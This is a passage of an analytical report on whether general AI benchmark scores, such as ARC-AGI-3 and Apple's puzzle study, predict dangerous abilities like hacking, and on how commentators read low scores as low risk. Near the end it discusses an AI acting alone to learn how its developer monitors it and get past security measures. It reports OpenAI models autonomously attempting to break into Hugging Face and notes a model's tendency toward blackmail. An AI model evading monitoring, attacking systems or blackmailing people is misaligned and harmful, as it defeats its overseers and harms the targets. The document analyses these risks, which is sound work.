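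The paper's other two examples contain an error. It gives 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, but applying the formula to the figures printed beside them yields 0.15% and 0.90%. The printed results match the formula only if the two categories' request frequencies are swapped. The general point still holds, but the error would reverse which category looks more urgent.

To include severity, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized AI platform in a year. They start with a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark and multiply it by the rest of the chain:

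- About 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get around the model's rules.
- About 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action.
- The platform answers 3.6 million queries a year.
- Each case costs $31,591 on average.

The result is about 0.43 cases and $13,600 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. The paper presents this estimate as an illustration because several of the inputs are rough substitutes for what a company would need to know.

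The review mostly covers tests of bias, offensive language and resistance to misuse, so its percentages don't describe cyber ranges. Much of its criticism still applies to those ranges. "Three of ten attacks succeeded" is a pass rate. AISI's ranges don't measure how many people would try such an attack, how many networks resemble the simulation or how much a successful attack would cost.

Goemans and colleagues had already explained in 2024 why they left such numbers out of their template. They thought that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for advanced AI, and that attaching test results to one would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed. They preferred a threshold described in words, though they accepted that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

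The copyright example shows why they were cautious. If each of its five inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the estimate could be off by a factor of about twelve, so the true figure could be anywhere from $1,200 to $160,000. For cyberattacks, some inputs would be far less certain. Even so, a wide range can be enough for a decision if every value in it is tolerable, or if none is. Setting out the inputs also lets critics dispute a particular one, such as the number of likely attackers, which they can't do when a developer gives only a pass rate and calls the remaining risk acceptable.

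## Whether general scores predict dangerous capability

Threat-focused evaluations are slow to build and run, but ARC Prize can publish a score on the day a model launches. If that score predicted the results of the slower tests, testers could skip many of them and focus on the models that looked worrying.

### Three models on both tests

In spring 2026, ARC Prize and AISI tested three of the same models.

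| Model | ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | AISI's expert cyber tasks | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | 52.4% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 48.6% | None reported |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's results. The expert tasks make up the hardest of four levels in a collection of 95 capture-the-flag tasks and include writing exploits for memory flaws and unpacking disguised malware.

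Both tests ranked the models in the same order, but this is weak evidence that the two tests' scores are related. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in six.

The differences on the games are also tiny. ARC Prize used 55 secret games for these scores. In a game of five levels, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total, so finishing one first level as efficiently as a person adds about 0.12 percentage points to a model's score. GPT-5.5 therefore leads Opus 4.7 by about two easy first levels, and GPT-5.4 leads it by a sixth of one. ARC Prize normally publishes a single run, and another run could easily have changed the order.

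Adding a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.6, does change the result. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the games, more than GPT-5.5, but it completed an average of only 16 steps of The Last Ones and never finished, whereas GPT-5.5 averaged about 22. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ranks Opus 4.6 below GPT-5.5 at hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and worse than GPT-5.5.

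The two organisations' rules on tools, memory and tokens also differed, and even the version of a model can vary between tests. Mythos Preview scored 73% on AISI's expert tasks in April and 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that testers used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners.

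### What a score near zero can reveal

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on a puzzle-solving test and 71.4% on a hacking test. A single ability could produce both scores if the puzzle test is much harder, so the gap doesn't prove that puzzle-solving and hacking are separate abilities.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a simple model of this, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare benchmarks:

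score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *s* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Scores follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a capability of 150 and *s* is 0.2 for both tests. It would score 73% on a test with a difficulty of 145 and 0.45% on a test with a difficulty of 177. So GPT-5.5's scores of 71.4% and 0.43% could differ this much even if the two abilities were perfectly related. But someone who saw only the 0.43% couldn't have guessed the 71.4% without knowing how hard each test was.

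A score near zero is also a poor measure of capability, because the curve is so flat there that a large improvement hardly changes the score. Similarly, a lorry scale shows roughly zero for both a letter and a parcel.

*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that, on FrontierMath's hardest problems, a score of 50% gives a capability estimate with an error of about 0.75 points on Epoch AI's scale, while a score of 95% gives an error of about 4 points. The error is larger at 95% because the curve relating capability to score is flatter there. Its steepness is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%.

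At 0.43%, the product is about 0.0043, so the error would be 58 times as large as at 50%. This probably overstates the error, because scores also vary less near zero. If they vary the way coin-toss results do, the error is about eight times as large. Either way, the spring scores on ARC-AGI-3 couldn't distinguish a slightly stronger model from a much stronger one.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

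The case that general scores predict danger is stronger when the scores come from many tests. Pupils who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in French, even though the subjects have little in common. Statisticians describe this with a common factor, a single quantity that accounts for the tendency of results to rise and fall together. It might reflect general ability, good schooling or a quiet place to do homework, and it is impossible to tell which from the statistics alone.

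AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when models rank in the same order on both and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Because scores on different benchmarks tend to agree, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind the index and found that one common factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it is.

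There is also a plausible reason to expect dangerous abilities to follow the same trend. AISI regards recent models' hacking skill as a by-product of improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, argues similarly that a system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will also understand explosives.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite earlier research which found that even on safety benchmarks, scores often rise simply because models become more capable. Those researchers call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents such gains as progress in safety.

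A much higher general score is a good reason to expect a model to be more dangerous, but a correlation of 0.68 is too weak for a precise prediction. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's score on one test reduces the typical error in predicting its score on another to √(1 − 0.68²), or about 73%, of what it would be otherwise.

The correlation is probably also lower among the models that a risk assessor wants to compare. Among children aged four to fourteen, the taller ones know more words because they are older, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to compare it with others from the same few months, whose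 order varies more from test to test.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so training a model to be better at mathematics also makes it better at hacking. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once.

If the link between general and dangerous abilities is deep, a developer can't easily raise a model's general score without also making it more dangerous. A contingent link lasts only as long as developers keep training for both. A company could leave hacking out of the training, or train a model for hacking and little else. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may have a low index score and still be very capable in its field.

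The evidence on why benchmark scores correlate is mixed. Epoch AI's analysis found a second, weaker factor that favoured computer-based tasks over vision and advanced mathematics, and nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics, which suggests slightly that the correlation depends on what developers choose to train for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports a result that points the other way: models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have used in training. Epoch AI still lists the cause of the correlation as an open question.

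ARC-AGI-3 may also fit the common factor less well than most benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that tests that are trivial for people but hard for AI don't fit on a single scale of difficulty. ARC Prize designs its games to be that kind of test.

### Which general tests track hacking

CAISI's July report allows a better comparison than the three models' ARC-AGI-3 results do, because one team ran every test. The team disabled the American models' outer safeguards for the capability tests.

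| Model | OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | PortBench (software) | ExploitBench (hacking) | CTF-Archive (hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 99.5% | 92.9% | 80.1% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.5% | 78.0% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.1% | 90.9% | 60.7% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.6% | 91.4% | 41.7% | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The mathematics scores are almost useless for predicting hacking ability. The best and worst models differ by less than one problem out of 30 on OTIS-AIME. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scores more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 beats Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science but is far behind it on both hacking tests.

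PortBench is a much better predictor. Its task is harmless, rewriting a program in another programming language, yet it ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. Two unrelated tests would have a one in 24 chance of producing the same order. PortBench separates the two models that are best at hacking from the other two, but the top two scores are too close to be sure of their order, and they don't reflect Mythos Preview's 16-point lead at writing exploits.

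This suggests that a general test predicts hacking best when it requires similar skills and is neither too easy nor too hard for the models. In an earlier comparison by CAISI, the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro predicted hacking poorly. Seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, but between 16.7% and 73.5% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. The model with the lowest MMLU-Pro score had the second-highest Cybench score. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.35, roughly half of Epoch AI's median.

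Hacking tests can have the same ceiling problem. When GPT-5.5 came out, many people thought it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests then available, and partly because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI then combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead.

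The cyber index mostly measures how well models write exploits, which Epoch AI found is a poor guide to how well they find flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but its advantage at finding flaws was less certain. Companies with access to it reported far more serious flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Since skill at writing exploits is such an imperfect guide to skill at finding flaws, a puzzle score is unlikely to be a better one.

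### Predicting harm from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to use the correlations formally. They measure uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

If 2% of novices complete a task alone and 10% complete it with AI, *U* is 5. They would then fit a regression, a formula that predicts *U* from a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores:

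*U* ≈ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*BM*ₙ

Each *BM* is a score on a public benchmark, and each *β* is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. Developers could apply the formula to every new model and run trials with people only as spot checks or when a model's predicted uplift is worryingly high.

This is a sensible use of general scores, because the weights would come from evidence about harm instead of an assumption that all benchmarks matter equally. It also keeps the human trials as a check. But it needs many comparable trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing ones have too few participants, often lack control groups and use incompatible methods. With ten benchmarks and only eight trials, a formula could fit every past result perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones.

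Another problem is that the ratio *U* is infinite when no one can do the task without AI but someone can with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny, but a regression can't use it. The formula would therefore be hardest to fit for the most worrying cases, in which AI makes something possible for the first time.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

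The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran something close to an experiment on whether a developer can separate hacking ability from general ability. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

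Moonshot removed both kinds of material, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version it had trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

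General scores rose in the meantime. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 61.2% on a test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. These scores compare the released model with K3, not with the uncut version, so they don't show whether the cuts reduced general ability.

The result supports both sides of the argument about prediction. The uncut version scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and 48 of those points remained after the cuts. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore came from training that had no obvious connection with security, as the deep explanation would predict. Anyone who expected, from K3.1 Pro's coding scores, that it would be much better at hacking than K3 would have been right.

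But the cuts also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and changed the model's rank. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, below the uncut version and above the released one. Someone comparing models by their coding scores could not have known whether K3.1 Pro would score above or below DeepSeek's model.

Kimi K3 shows more clearly that a model can be strong in general ability but weak at hacking. It did well on general benchmarks, but when the British and American institutes tested it on ExploitBench, it scored only 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap may come from K3's training data. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 could have learned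 programming and general knowledge from those answers but very little hacking. If this is right, a developer's choice of training data can produce a large gap between general ability and hacking ability even when the developer isn't trying to make the model safer.

### Which threats depend on general intelligence

A low general score is less reassuring when a model could cause harm without working out much for itself. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that its games test: exploring, working out how an environment behaves, setting goals, and making and carrying out a plan. For many kinds of harm, a person or a published method can supply most of these.

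Someone who wants help with a known attack has already chosen the goal and can find the method online. The model has to adapt existing code to the target and fix it when it fails. This takes technical skill but very little ability to learn something new, so a low score on unfamiliar games is almost no evidence that the model can't help.

Breaking into a whole network is more demanding. On The Last Ones, the model has to explore and keep track of a long plan, but the testers give it the goal, and it has probably read about the types of weakness involved. Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts, although it never gained full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. It evidently didn't need to be very good at the hardest technical work to complete a long attack against weak defences.

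ARC Prize's study of 160 replays helps explain how a model can be good at attacking company networks and bad at ARC Prize's games. It found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking new games for old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. This habit is a serious handicap in games designed to be unlike any other, but it may be the right approach against a company network, which probably resembles thousands of others.

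Biological weapons probably fall in the middle. Much of the necessary knowledge is in textbooks, but experiments fail in ways no textbook describes, and a model would have to diagnose the problem from a novice's account. A person in the laboratory can try things and report what happened, so the model doesn't have to do all the exploring.

An AI system that pursued its own aims against its developer's wishes would need all four abilities. It would have to find out how its developer monitors it, choose intermediate goals, and recover from mistakes without human help. ARC Prize argues that agents in the real world will meet unfamiliar tools and procedures, and will fail there in the same ways they fail in the games.

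Some of the replays make this argument fairly convincing. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. It then applied the same misunderstanding to the second level and never recovered. An AI system that got past one security measure by luck, and drew the wrong lesson from it, might well give itself away at the next.

GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. In a game about reflections, it noticed the mirror effect but kept switching to other theories, including Tetris and Pong. A human partner could have told it which idea to pursue, so this weakness matters much less when a person is using the model to do harm than when the model is acting alone.

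A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the threat model changes the value of a low score. Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance that a model is capable of some harm, and the model then scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

- **Help with a known attack.** Models that can help are just as likely to score below 1% as models that can't. The estimate stays at 20%. This is close to the real situation in spring 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, including one that could complete The Last Ones.
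- **An AI system acting alone in unfamiliar surroundings.** A capable model would score below 1% only 10% of the time, and an incapable one 95% of the time. The odds fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 38, and the estimate drops to 2.6%.

The second case depends on the assumed 10%, and nobody has measured the real figure. It could be much higher if the system's surroundings were more familiar than the argument assumes. A developer's computers mostly run ordinary software, and the model may have helped to write some of it. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI models acting on their own tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face, and the company stopped them only with considerable effort. The highest published Standard score for an OpenAI model at the time was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%, although the models involved may have been stronger, unreleased ones.

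A system might also learn after its release. Epoch AI warns that if models can improve through repeated attempts, tests before release can't show the limit of what they will be able to do. It looks for this ability by having models play the same long board game repeatedly, and by August 2026 they had shown little or no improvement. This is somewhat reassuring about systems acting alone, and a sudden rise in scores on such a test would be a useful warning.

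The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are no longer as reassuring about the leading models, several of which scored above 97% by November once they could keep their earlier reasoning.

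## Low scores on general tests cited as evidence of low risk

The argument from a low score to low risk usually has two steps. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be a long way off because a model fails a test of general intelligence. The second is that AI can't be very dangerous yet if AGI is a long way off. Columnists often made the first claim in 2025 and 2026. The second is much harder to find in print, and some writers who seem to imply it were worried about AI for other reasons.

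### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple published a study that set off a wide argument about whether AI models can reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that researchers can make harder one piece at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 255 for eight.
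- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. With *n* of each colour this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

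The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. They had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and couldn't run code.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, about eight discs on Tower of Hanoi but only three pairs on River Crossing. As puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a step-by-step method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

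Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledged that their puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning and drew no conclusion about harm.

### What the collapse measured

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of Apple's Tower of Hanoi test. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 discs and about 82,000 with 13, which is over the token limit. No model could have passed with more than 12 discs, and Apple has since removed those cases.

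But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggests that they stopped by choice. One model wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If a model only stopped early, the moves it did list should be correct, but Apple found that with eight discs the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

Occasional slips could also add up to a collapse, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy seems to have fallen too fast for a constant rate of slips to explain. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, it gets through *M* moves without a mistake with probability *q*^*M*. Apple describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as nearly perfect with five discs. If that means it solved 95% of those 31-move puzzles, the same rate of slips would give it about 80% with seven discs and about two thirds with eight. Its accuracy with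 eight was close to zero, so the slips must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. We can't tell from accuracy scores alone whether the model lost track, as Apple thinks, or stopped taking care over a long and tedious list.

Lawsen's second objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked the models as failing it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports the same flaw. Apple has dropped these cases too, but points out that most models had already failed with three pairs. This is Apple's best evidence, because the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. Apple's explanation is that larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, and therefore in the models' training data.

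Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of a list of moves. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen admits that he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

Apple replies that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that produces one may only be repeating it. Its researchers compare the test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand although software could do it. This is a good reason to ban programs from a test of reasoning, but it doesn't matter for estimating danger, because an attacker can use a method whether the model worked it out or repeated it from its training data.

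Apple's researchers also ask how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. Here they do infer practical ability from a puzzle score, and that inference fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Lawsen tested, couldn't list 255 moves correctly but could write a program to list 32,767. A year later, GPT-5.5 managed the long sequence of steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company, despite scoring almost zero on ARC-AGI-3.

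### How columnists used the Apple study

In the Guardian article *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the chances of models such as Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He pointed out that Herb Simon, a founder of AI research, had solved Tower of Hanoi with a computer in 1957.

Apple's result supports part of Marcus's argument, because a system that fails an 11-move puzzle after reading the rules isn't generally intelligent in any strong sense. But Marcus also predicted what such models would become, and a test of models from early 2025 is weak evidence about their successors.

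Marcus's own idea of AGI also makes the test less suitable. He wants a machine that combines human adaptability with the reliability of ordinary computing, and he says we invented computers to handle long, tedious problems. A model that writes a program and lets the computer run it does roughly what he describes, but Apple's rules forbade this approach.

Marcus told his readers that "we can never fully trust generative AI" because its results are too hit-or-miss. The Apple study gives fairly good support to this warning about relying on AI. But Marcus did not say that AI was safe, and it would be a mistake to take his warning as reassurance about misuse, because an attacker can often just try again.

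Christopher Mims drew a similar lesson in a Wall Street Journal column that Bownds (2025) reposted as *AI ‘The Illusion of Thinking’*. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all been promising that AI would transform society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had just written that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". Mims reported that a growing number of researchers didn't believe this, and gave the Apple paper as his main evidence.

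Mims acknowledged in the column that AI can do harm. He wrote that "one of the biggest dangers of AI is that we overestimate its abilities". He included military use and children's education among the areas where people already rely on it, and noted that a model had shown a tendency towards blackmail.

Mims overstated how easy the puzzles are when he said "even a precocious child could solve" them with a little instruction. A child playing Tower of Hanoi can see the discs, but the models had to write out hundreds of moves and keep track of the discs in text. Marcus, who also made the comparison with a child, conceded that many people make mistakes with eight discs.

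Some of the trade press went further than either columnist, at least in its headlines. RCR Wireless' *Work-shy AI collapses under questioning* announced in its headline that Apple had debunked the "AGI myth", though the article also reports Apple's more modest statement that reasoning models are still poorly understood.

The best defence of all three is that they were answering a claim about general intelligence. When a company's chief executive says that superintelligence is close, it is reasonable to test the company's models on unfamiliar logic puzzles, which are a much better test of that claim than a cyber range. How much the results show depends on the date in the claim. Altman also wrote about the decade ahead in the essay, as Mims quotes it, and a model's failure in 2025 is very little evidence about 2035.

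### The launch of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched its games on 25 March 2026 and again invited comparisons between machines and people. Every leading model scored below 1% under rules that required them to play without instructions, tools or special software.

eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* set those scores against recent claims about AGI. OpenAI had renamed a division "AGI Deployment", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, had said that AGI was "already in the room". eWeek described the benchmark as a test of such claims, which is a fair use of it.

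However, eWeek misreported the human result, writing that "100% of human testers solved every environment on their first try". ARC Prize had claimed only that at least two people could finish each game, and more than half of the attempts at the public games had failed. The models were still far behind people, but eWeek's readers would have thought that people rarely failed a game.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* was more careful, and warned that the scoring penalizes inefficient play. It also reported Chollet's argument that either AGI is possible, and a true AGI will eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, or AI is merely a tool for automation and will always need a person to step in when a task is new.

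If any AGI would solve the games, as Chollet's first position holds, then a model that can't solve them isn't an AGI. That implies low risk only if nothing short of an AGI can be dangerous, and Chollet's second position shows why that is doubtful. A tool that needs a person to step in is still useful to a criminal, who can provide that help.

Neither ARC Prize's launch announcement nor The Decoder's article mentions danger. A reader reassured by the low scores would have had to reconsider within weeks, when AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed its simulated attack on a company.

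The scores soon stopped supporting even the valid inference, that AI learns more slowly than people do. In April, ARC Prize introduced its data on human players with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games with the Provider Adapter, and at its highest reasoning setting it used, on average, 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

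ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, which is consistent with Chollet's argument that solving the games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. A low score therefore counts strongly against AGI, but a high score leaves the question open.

ARC Prize also presents its benchmarks to policymakers as an early warning. The foundation held a briefing on AI benchmarks with the Congressional Staff Association on Artificial Intelligence, and in its invitation it described benchmarks as "early indicators of inflection points" that often come before the public or politicians notice a change. The Decoder gives ARC-AGI-1 as an example, since it was probably the first test to reveal the breakthrough in reasoning models such as o3.

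Even if a rise in a benchmark's scores gives early warning of danger, low scores are reassuring only if the benchmark misses few dangerous changes. In spring 2026, scores on the games stayed low despite a large one, the models' new ability to finish a long simulated attack. Congressional staff would have been right to take a sudden rise in those scores seriously, but they should not have waited for one before worrying about hacking.

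### David Sacks and the clustering of models

On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The post is the clearest case of an official using benchmarks to argue against warnings about AI, though it doesn't involve low scores. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported it the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced it in full.

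Sacks used "Doomer narratives" to mean predictions of a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves every rival behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Sacks thought the opposite was happening. He wrote that "the leading models are clustering around similar performance benchmarks", that models were specialising in different things, and that companies kept overtaking each other with new releases. He argued that rivals could not overtake a company that had already taken off.

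Sacks praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" in his post and called it great engineering, so critics are wrong to treat the post as a claim that AI progress had stalled. He also wrote that the race was dynamic, "so this could change", and repeated near the end that nothing guaranteed the situation would last.

Sacks had a reasonable point against the scenario he described. If one company had secretly reached a runaway lead by August 2025 and was selling the result, its products should have been far ahead of everyone else's, but no company's were. This is good evidence that no take-off had happened yet, at least in the products on sale. It is much weaker evidence that none will happen, because the companies might have been close together in 2025 even if a take-off were coming in 2028.

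Scores can also cluster because of the test itself. In autumn 2026, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored within 2.5 points of each other on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the same three models were 31 points apart. The test had become so easy with the adapter that it no longer separated the models, so the adapter scores alone would have made the companies look level.

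Even if the leading models are equally capable, that doesn't limit how capable they are. Five equally weak models and five equally dangerous ones would cluster in the same way. Sacks's argument is therefore relevant to the danger that one AI system, or the company that owns it, will dominate everyone else, but not to whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers.

Clustering could increase the risk of misuse. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of keeping a dangerous ability out of an attacker's hands. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the attacker needs only one to fail. Sacks also welcomed open models, which he said offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. That is good for customers, but developers have little control over how people use a model once anyone can download it.

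Sacks did make one claim about a general ability, writing that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" and needed people to prompt them and check their work. He used this to argue that fears of mass unemployment were overblown. Setting goals without instructions is one of the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests. By September 2026, Astra was doing this in nearly every game, although the designers had built a goal into each one for it to find.

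The argument changed a little as others repeated it. Axios kept to the narrow version, reporting that the fear of one dominant model "now looks far-fetched", and quoted Sacks as saying this could change. Fortune (2025) listed competition between companies first among Sacks's four reasons why "AI's impact on the economy is just fine". Competition might well keep prices down and spread the profits, but it doesn't show that jobs are safe, since five equally good models can replace the same workers as one. Sacks had based his case about jobs on the need for human supervision instead.

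The economist Tyler Cowen, who reposted Sacks on Marginal Revolution, went further than Sacks in that he thought OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, though he was pleased with it, counted against the more extreme scenarios for AI, "whether destructive or utopian". Some destructive scenarios depend on a sudden take-off, and a good but unspectacular new model is mild evidence against those, but a person could use a model in an attack without any take-off.

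### Reports, hearings and the meaning of AGI

It is hard to find hearings, government reports or think-tank briefs that cite the Apple study or the ARC tests to argue that risk is low. The argument seems to circulate mainly in columns and social media posts, where a writer can describe a model's low score and leave readers to infer that the risk is low. A government report has to state that inference explicitly, and it doesn't look convincing to say that a model can't help a hacker because it can't solve a puzzle.

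Officials are more likely to encounter only the first step, the claim that AGI is distant. How they should interpret that claim depends on how the writer defines AGI. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A model that learns slowly but has already practised most kinds of office work could meet RAND's definition and fail ARC Prize's.

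The choice of definition also moves the forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median was 2116 for the similar-sounding "full automation of labour", which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even rewording the question without changing the definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. An official who reads that AGI is "remote" therefore learns little about when any particular ability will arrive.

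Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments match the evidence to the decision. Employment policies can respond to changes in the labour market, while safety and security measures should depend on what models can do and whether those capabilities change an existing balance, such as that between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. They also warn against relying on any single benchmark, because scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 nearly did so in six months.

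The report suggests signs that should make planners reconsider a long AGI timeline, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects by itself or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Completing the software projects would also be a useful warning about hacking, because they require many of the same skills. A model could complete them while still failing at puzzles like Apple's.

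## Threat-test results cited as general ability or as proven harm

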